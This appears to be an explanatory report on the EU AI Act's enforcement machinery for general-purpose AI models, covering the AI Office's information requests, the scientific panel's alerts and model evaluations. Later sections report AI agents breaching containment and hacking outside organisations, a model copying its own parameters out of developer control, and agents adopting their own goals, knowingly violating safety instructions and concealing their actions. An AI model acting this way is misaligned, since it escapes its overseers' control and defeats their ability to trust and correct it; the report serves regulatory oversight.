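# The EU AI Office's powers to order mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of general-purpose AI models

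## What the EU requires of general-purpose AI models and who enforces it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. A company may release such a model in the EU without anyone's approval. If the model is among the most capable, the company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. After release, the Commission can act through its AI Office to demand documents, test the model, require changes to it, take it off the market and fine the company.

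The Act treats high-risk AI systems differently from general-purpose models. A model is one component of an AI system, which also needs things like a user interface before anyone can use it. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, for example in law enforcement or border control. Their makers will have to complete a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling them, as the European Commission explains in its answers to frequent questions. Those rules don't apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas sets out in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). General-purpose models need no such assessment, either now or once those rules apply, so the only judgement of a model's safety required by the day of its release is the developer's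 own.

### Which models the rules cover

The law defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence across many distinct tasks. Both are hard for a developer to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add an indicator. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model that exceeds it may still be too narrow to meet the definition, and a versatile model may meet the definition with less computation.

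The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition appears alongside *Article 55* in a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

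Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the general-purpose indicator. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's autonomy and use of tools. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes.

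The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of a model's danger, but developers can estimate it in advance. They have to reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. *Article 52* then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive the notice well before the model is available to customers. If it discovers a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model on its own initiative.

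A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission's view is that safeguards don't count towards this argument, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The provider would therefore have to show that the model presents no systemic risk even without them. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

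The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. They apply wherever the company is based. Purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least if the model is essential to a service the company offers to others in the EU or if its use affects the rights of people there. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as went into the original, which few modifications currently come close to.

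### What providers must do

Four duties apply to general-purpose models at large, under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
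- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, with the same exception for open-source models. This administrative requirement is the closest Chapter V comes to a condition for entering the market.

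Article 55 contains the safety duties, which apply only to systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission interprets this incident duty as covering serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

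Providers do all of this work on their own models. Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain after mitigation. Developers and the Commission needed more specific standards to hold each other to, and most of these are in a voluntary document.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, with input from companies and other interested groups. It gives providers one way to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models have systemic risk.

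Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Providers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but those that don't must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta must do this for every duty that applies to it, and xAI for transparency and copyright.

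Signing the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption that it meets its duties, as the Future of Life Institute points out in its overview of the enforcement rules. Compliance with a European harmonised standard will give that presumption for the duties the standard covers, once such a standard exists. Signatories benefit instead from the Commission's promise to focus on whether they adhere to the Code and to extend them "increased trust". This is a sensible use of a small office's time, but it also means that supervision of most of the leading developers starts from commitments they chose to accept and reports they write themselves.

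### Who enforces the rules

*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the member states and the Commission. Member states have only a small role in enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). The Office, which had 145 staff in July 2026, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Its staff question the company and examine the model, but the Commission makes the formal decisions.

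National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems in their own countries, although the July 2026 amendments made the AI Office responsible for many of the systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A national authority cannot bring a case under Chapter V against a model's provider, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply that information.

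The member states are represented collectively on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model. Neither this requirement nor the duties to inform the Board give it a veto.

A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists provides expertise. It first met shortly before the powers took effect. The panel can send the AI Office a reasoned warning about a model, called a qualified alert. Under *Article 90*, the Commission can use its powers in response once it has told the Board. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

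People outside these bodies can also report problems to the Office. Companies that build systems on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about its provider, and the Commission has opened a channel for them. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool. The general public has fewer options, since the Commission's own complaint tool covers AI systems but not models. The Future of Life Institute suggests that people might complain about a model to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it concedes that nobody has yet confirmed this reading. The Institute does seem right that if the Commission monitors signatories mainly through their adherence to the Code, outside complaints and alerts become more important for catching what the Code or the company has missed.

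### From when, and with which tools

Providers of models that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2025 have had to comply with their duties under the AI Act since that date, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. During the year between, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical compliance dialogues, informal talks in which it questions a provider about its safety work, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It had also promised to treat signatories that could not yet meet every commitment as acting in good faith. The law firm WSGR notes that the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not change these dates.

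Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model, whatever name each version carries. A release with a new name in late 2026 may therefore still legally be an old model, and its provider may have months left to comply. The Commission acknowledges this and adds that telling old models from new ones may require technical details that are not public. Until August 2027, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the duties already apply to a particular product. The Commission chose this way of counting models for legal certainty and describes it as the approach "for now".

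Where they do apply, a case would normally begin with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls "a first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for when these are not sufficient. The next step would be a formal request for documents or answers under *Article 91*. The AI Office or its appointed experts could then evaluate the model, and a qualified alert from the scientific panel might prompt them to do so. After that, the Commission could use *Article 93* to require the provider to take steps to comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer mitigation commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the likely order, but the law does not oblige the Commission to follow it. The AI Office can make a formal request or take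 a measure without first opening a structured dialogue, and it can evaluate a model without a prior alert. Two steps do depend on earlier ones. The Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and the Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 attaches no such precondition to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

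## How the AI Office obtains documents and answers

A provider holds most of the evidence about its own model, including test results, the risk assessment and incident records. The AI Office has to get that evidence from the provider, and it usually begins by asking informally.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The European Commission said that the AI Office would continue its technical compliance dialogues after August 2026 and "if anything, intensify" them. Staff use these dialogues to get providers to assess and reduce risks better. The talks can start early, because the European Commission (2025) encourages providers in its guidelines to cooperate informally while they are still training a model. It also expects providers of systemic-risk models to report to the Office proactively. Staff may therefore hear about a problem before the model is on sale and before anyone has to decide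 whether it breaks the law.

The Office can't compel much in these talks. Article 53 gives providers a general duty to cooperate with the Commission, but a question asked in a dialogue has no legal deadline, and the Act sets no specific fine for leaving it unanswered. In March, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even in the training-data summary that the Act requires them to publish (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office had no formal powers then, so the same companies may be more forthcoming now.

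It's less clear what happens if a company answers an informal question untruthfully. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted words don't mention Article 91, so the Commission could argue that they cover statements made in any conversation. The more natural reading limits them to formal requests, because Article 91 requires the Commission to warn a company of this fine when it sends a formal request, and a company in informal talks has had no such warning.

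### Formal requests under Article 91

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model. A provider that can't produce the technical documentation has probably broken its duty to keep it. The Commission can also demand any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", which might cover security arrangements, incident logs or the reasoning behind a decision to release the model.

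Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets. The European Commission undertakes to keep what it receives confidential, which protects the company but also means that outside researchers won't normally be able to check the answers. The Commission can use Article 91 to demand documents and answers only from the provider, not from outside testers the provider has hired or from its cloud supplier. The Article also gives the Commission no right to search offices or interview staff.

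Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act provides for this step, unlike the technical compliance dialogues, but says little about how to conduct it. The AI Office could sensibly use the dialogue to find out which documents exist before drafting its questions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, the Commission has five years to fine a provider for a given act. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does a formal request.

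The request itself must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the Commission requires;
- the deadline for supplying it;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline. When the Commission sets one, the implementing regulation requires it to weigh the interests concerned, including the need to proceed with the investigation. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its work. Documents are sent digitally with a qualified electronic signature, and a file that the Commission can't open generally counts as not received. The regulation also provides for real-time information sharing through a software interface, using a method and for a duration set by the Commission, so in principle the Commission could receive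 a continuing feed of data from a provider as well as a set of documents.

The provider or its representative must reply. If the provider is a company, the reply must come from people authorized to represent it by law or under its statutes. Lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

The Commission can request information without accusing a provider of wrongdoing. It can send a request before it opens proceedings, and may never open any. In early December 2026, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

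There is some doubt about what happens when a provider doesn't reply. The first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. EU competition law uses a similar term for a request that a company may leave unanswered without risking a fine, though any answer it gives must not be misleading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar procedure for AI, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and only then does the company risk a fine for silence. However, Article 91 doesn't distinguish between two kinds of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request made under Article 91. The second chance therefore looks like the Commission's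 own choice, and the Commission could presumably stop offering it if companies used it to delay.

### Monitoring, complaints and whistleblowers

The Office needs some idea of what might be wrong before it can ask a useful question. Under *Article 89* (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), it may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. For a signatory of the Code of Practice, monitoring largely means comparing what the company reports with what it promised. According to the European Commission, the Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code coherently. If monitoring reveals a possible problem, the Office can start an investigation on its own initiative, according to *Recital 162* (as published by the European Commission).

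The AI Office also gets information from complaints by downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on a model. Under Article 89, a complaint has to describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the model's provider infringed them. It can include information the complainant gathered on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) supplies a form and encourages companies to attach evidence. They can submit the form in any official EU language. Complainants must identify themselves, but the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially.

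These companies can notice some failures because they know whether the provider gave them adequate documentation and see how the model behaves in their own products. They're much less likely to know about a worrying result from the developer's internal tests, and a business that depends on a model may hesitate to complain about its supplier. A complaint also doesn't guarantee that the Commission will open proceedings. If it does, it must let the complainant give its views before closing them without a decision on a fine. The implementing regulation gives complainants no equivalent right if their complaint never leads to proceedings.

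Insiders can fill part of this gap. The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, and employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. The inbox may matter most, since a first report will often be too vague to act on. In later messages, an employee could tell the Office which experiment to ask about and roughly when it took place.

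For the first eight months, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on that anonymity. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch that legal protection would apply only from August 2026, leaving early users exposed to retaliation if their employer identified them.

### What signing the Code changes

Signatories of the Code can expect fewer questions from the Office than non-signatories. The Commission has promised them "increased trust" because it expects them to be open about the measures they take. A provider that hasn't signed must report its measures to the Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code, so the Code is something of a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

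Throughout a model's life, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to test the model. The Commission says this is because it will understand less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes they make to a model. A provider that signs only part of the Code, like xAI, loses the Code's benefits for the rest. The Commission may also count commitments kept under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

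If the Office asks signatories fewer questions, it may come to treat good reporting as a sign of safe models, even though a company that reports well could easily produce a dangerous one. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) suggested sending requests to every signatory to establish a routine baseline and reveal failures to follow the Code "before those gaps harden into accepted practice". Christoph argued that if the Office waited for a specific failure, companies would conclude that it meant to be reactive. Christoph also thought that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would give Meta a reason to sign.

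The Office's early practice has been more selective than that. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in August that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, but the Office sent them formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting.

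### What a request can't reach

An official can't ask for a particular experiment by name without knowing that the company ran it. The official can ask more broadly, for instance for every evaluation of a model's hacking ability since a certain date, but the law limits how broad a request can be. The closest guide to those limits is EU competition law, under which the Commission has demanded information from companies for decades. In *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, an opinion for the Court of Justice on a request to a cement company, Wahl (2015) treated proportionality and the Commission's statement of its reasons as key issues. The Court annulled that request in 2016 because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely.

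The Commission probably has more discretion under Article 91, since it can request information to assess compliance without suspecting an infringement. It still has to state its purpose and specify what it wants, and any information beyond the required documentation must be necessary for that assessment. A developer could challenge a demand for everything it knows about a model.

The problem is harder when the information doesn't exist. Suppose a developer never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its documents might all be accurate and complete without mentioning the danger. Article 91 covers documentation and information, but it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to run a new experiment to answer a question. The Commission might argue that "additional information" includes results a company could easily produce, but that would stretch the wording.

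Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so the Office can ask a provider which tests it decided against and why. If the reasons are poor, omitting a test may itself be an infringement, but it is difficult to show that the state of the art included that test. The European Commission acknowledges that external model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent, which gives a provider plenty of room to defend its choices. The Office can instead test the model itself under Article 92.

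Companies also have some protection against incriminating themselves, which the Court of Justice established in 1989 in *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*. While investigating Orkem for price-fixing, the Commission asked for details of every measure the company had considered or adopted to support certain price initiatives. The Court held that the Commission was trying to make Orkem admit the infringement, which the Commission itself had to prove. But the protection is narrow. In a parallel case involving Solvay, decided the same day on the same grounds, the European Court of Justice (1989) held that companies have no general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves.

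The Court of First Instance again distinguished facts from admissions in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). A company had to give factual answers and hand over existing documents, even if they helped to prove the case against it. But it could refuse to describe the purpose of meetings where the Commission suspected companies had fixed prices.

These are all competition cases, so we can only infer whether they apply to the AI Act. But they rest on the general rights of the defence, so a similar rule probably holds. If so, the Commission could ask a developer for the results of all its tests for dangerous capabilities, the dates on which managers saw them and the risk assessment it wrote before release. It couldn't make the developer answer a question such as "In what respects did your risk assessment fall short of Article 55?" This shouldn't hamper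 the Office much, because the evidence it most needs is test results and internal records. But officials would have to work out for themselves whether those records amount to an infringement.

### Fines for incomplete or misleading answers

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching a safety duty. Christoph gives a lower maximum for failures to comply with information requests, but the current text of the Article sets only one maximum.

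Suppose the Commission asks for all of a model's cybersecurity evaluations and the company leaves out one in which the model broke into a protected network. To fine the company, the Commission would need to show that the evaluation existed, that the request covered it and that the company left it out intentionally or negligently. It wouldn't need to show that the model could cause serious harm in the real world, which experts might dispute for months. The company could still be fined if its lawyers hadn't known what its researchers had found, because failing to check could be negligent.

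The law firm Wilson Sonsini recommends that providers decide who is responsible for answering requests and set up legal review and accuracy checks. These procedures should make false statements less common, though careful lawyers may also trim answers to only what the question requires. An answer is incomplete only if it omits something the Commission asked for, so a company can lawfully leave out bad news that a narrow question doesn't cover.

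The deterrent effect of a fine also depends on the chance of discovery. If a company hides a test result, the Office will probably learn of it only from an insider, from an incident or from its own testing. Even if discovery comes late, the Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of misleading information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results. Verification would also help with honest mistakes. If a provider tests a model carefully, reports everything and wrongly concludes that the model is safe, the Office would have to find the error in the evidence or by testing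 the model itself.

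## How the scientific panel warns the AI Office

The scientific panel can help the AI Office find errors that a provider has missed. Article 68 of the Act creates the panel and gives it tasks such as developing ways to evaluate models and advising on which ones present systemic risk. The panel can also issue qualified alerts about particular models. Article 90 gives the grounds for an alert, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the procedure.

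### Grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the panel issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Act doesn't define this phrase. On a natural reading, the panel has to say which model could cause what harm, and roughly how. For example, a warning that chatbots might help terrorists would be too vague, but a warning that a named model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent would probably qualify. "At Union level" presumably excludes purely local problems.

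The panel may also issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model's capabilities, impact or training computation meet the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. It doesn't have to predict any harm. The Commission might then designate the model as having systemic risk, and the provider would take on the safety duties in Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This ground is most useful when a developer hasn't notified the Commission of a model or doesn't realise that the model has crossed the computation threshold.

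An alert must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. Unlike a downstream company making a complaint, the panel doesn't have to identify which provisions the provider may have infringed, so it can warn about a dangerous model even if its provider seems to have followed every rule.

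### The vote and the Office's decision

Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but issuing one requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 out of 60. The Commission justified this threshold by the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. Because the majority is based on all members rather than votes cast, abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against.

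The panel's rules of procedure could soften this. They must cover voting "including through silence procedure", under which a proposal typically passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, absent members would help an alert pass. The AI Office has a say in these rules because the panel can adopt them only in agreement with its secretariat, which the Office provides jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

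The Office has two weeks from the time an alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require measures. At any time before deciding, the Office can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this, so it could keep delaying a decision by making further requests.

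The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". This wording is stronger than Article 90, under which the Commission "may" use its powers. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give the panel reasons and provides no appeal. The Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but has no equivalent duty when it closes one. If the Office acts, a rapporteur (the panel member leading the work) and two other members advise the Commission on what to do.

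The public may not hear about the panel's alerts. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal confidential information, but alerts aren't on the regulation's list of documents to publish. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, commented on the draft regulation. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) called for a deadline for handling the panel's requests and for publication of the Office's decisions on them, with reasons. The final regulation includes the deadline but doesn't require the decisions to be published.

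There are decent reasons for keeping an alert secret at first. Publishing it could point attackers to a flaw the company hasn't fixed, or harm the company over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. These reasons are much weaker once the Office has closed the alert, especially if it found nothing to worry about.

The Commission can investigate a model without an alert, so an alert mainly forces a decision. A few experts can raise a concern with the Office informally, but the Office then has no deadline for dealing with it.

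### Asking for a company's documents

The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider under Article 91, but it can't demand them itself. At least a third of its members, 20 out of 60, must authorise a rapporteur to make the request. This lower threshold is sensible because it lets a minority look into a suspicion that most members don't yet share.

Only the Commission can appoint the rapporteur, and the regulation says that it "may" do so but doesn't require it to. Members who start work on an alert on their own initiative therefore need the Commission's cooperation before they can request any documents. They would apparently also be unpaid, since the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

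A request must show that the information is necessary for the rapporteur's task and limited to what the task requires. The Office weighs this need against the company's trade secrets. As before, it has two weeks to decide, starting once the request is complete. It can refuse, but here it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them.

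If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request with a deadline for replying. If the deadline were three weeks, the process would take seven: two for the Office to consider the panel's request, three for the company to reply, and two for the Office to consider the panel's alert. Panel members would also need time to read the documents and vote. That is slow for an emergency, when the panel would do better to send an alert based on the evidence it already has and leave the Office to get the documents.

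The regulation lets only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, see what the company sent, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information solely for the stated purpose and explain how it will stay confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. If 31 members then voted for an alert, at least 28 would be relying on their colleagues' account of documents they hadn't read, and confidentiality might limit how much those colleagues could tell them.

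ICCL wanted to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on the panel's requests, because professional secrecy already binds every member, but the Commission kept them. Some restriction is reasonable, since sixty readers are more likely to leak something than three. But the restriction makes it harder to win a majority when the evidence is confidential.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, later than its own plans required. It had intended to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months, so it could not issue alerts during that time.

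Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for computing, is also a member. According to the European Commission, most members are academics, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

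The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise and required candidates to show experience in at least one. The areas include evaluating models, assessing and reducing risks, cyber offence, the security of providers' systems, and measuring the computation used in training. One area covers misuse, such as chemical and biological weapons, and another covers risks from a model's own behaviour, such as deception and self-replication. An alert would probably fall within the expertise of only some members, and the others would have to decide how far to trust those members' judgement.

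At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these countries should have at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies. Before the appointments, Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the job, and wanted the Commission to prefer specialists with experience of testing models outside the leading companies. On the published list, 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has at least one. The other 11 places went to researchers from countries including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China.

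Panel members can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests covering jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments. An earlier draft of the regulation barred "financial or other interests in a provider" altogether. Under the final rules, someone who had a contract to test a developer's models could join the panel if the contract ended before they applied and they declared it.

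Zenner argued that such ties are common among the best researchers and needn't be a problem if enough members have none. That seems right for an alert, which needs 31 votes. It's less reassuring for a request for documents, where a single rapporteur decides what to look for and is one of perhaps three people who read the answers.

### The meeting of 9 October 2026

The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen of the Commission on 9 October 2026. They discussed loss-of-control incidents, in which people fail to direct or stop an AI system. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. The meeting also covered monitorability, meaning how well people can check what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

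After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to Uuk's summary of press coverage, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

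The Commission had not announced any qualified alerts by early December 2026. The panel may have issued one confidentially, but its work seems to have been at an early stage. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, loss of control and several kinds of misuse.

So far, the panel has influenced an investigation by suggesting questions, which doesn't require 31 votes. For incidents the Office already knew about, this was probably more useful than an alert, but it depends on the Office wanting the panel's help. Suggesting questions also doesn't entitle members to read the replies, since the regulation's right of access covers only information that the panel itself has asked the Commission to obtain.

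### What the panel can show from outside

Experts without routine access to company data can often meet the standard for an alert, because they need only a reason to suspect a risk, not proof that it exists. The easiest cases involve models that anyone can use. If panel members found that a few simple prompts made a chatbot produce working attacks on hospital software, they could name the model, the harm and how it might happen. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they could also remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

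They can't do that with a closed model. If it refuses to help with a biological weapon, they may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but also has a safeguard that someone will eventually get around. The developer can find out by testing a version without safeguards.

A suspicion that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions may be easier to support. Outsiders can estimate the computation used in training from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. These estimates are rough but may be good enough. Suppose the panel estimates that a model took 5 × 10^25 operations and could be wrong by a factor of three either way. Even the low end, about 1.7 × 10^25, is above the threshold of 10^25. If the estimate were 2 × 10^25, the low end would fall below the threshold, but the panel would still have reason to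 suspect that the model qualified. The Commission could then ask the company for the true figure.

Incidents also provide public evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate United Nations panel of 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio, assessed an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. It did not predict severe loss of control.

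This would surely be reason to suspect a risk, but much of it concerns how companies train agents in general, and an alert must concern a particular model. The panel would need to say whether the model involved, or its replacement, still poses the danger and whether that danger extends to the EU. The companies hold much of this evidence, so the Office had to ask them how often containment had failed and what they had changed.

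Recursive self-improvement fits Article 90 even less well. It happens mostly inside companies, and the worry is often about the overall pace of development rather than any one model. The panel could advise the Office on it, but would struggle to write an alert unless a company had published a lot about its own research.

The panel can gather evidence at hearings. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. That suits academics and outside testers, but an employee who knew about a worrying internal result would be safer using the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The panel has no automatic right to see reports made through it.

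The panel may also face a legal obstacle when it warns about models that are still being tested. Euronews reports that the recent incidents have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the Office could close an alert about such a model without disputing the panel's evidence.

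## How the AI Office tests a model itself

The AI Office can examine a model itself under Article 92 if the company's documents don't answer a question or the Office doubts one of the company's results. Most of the work would be giving the model tasks and trying to get past its safeguards, but the Office can also ask to inspect the model's internals and the computers that run it.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

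The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting documents first. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert as a particular reason for such an investigation but doesn't require one.

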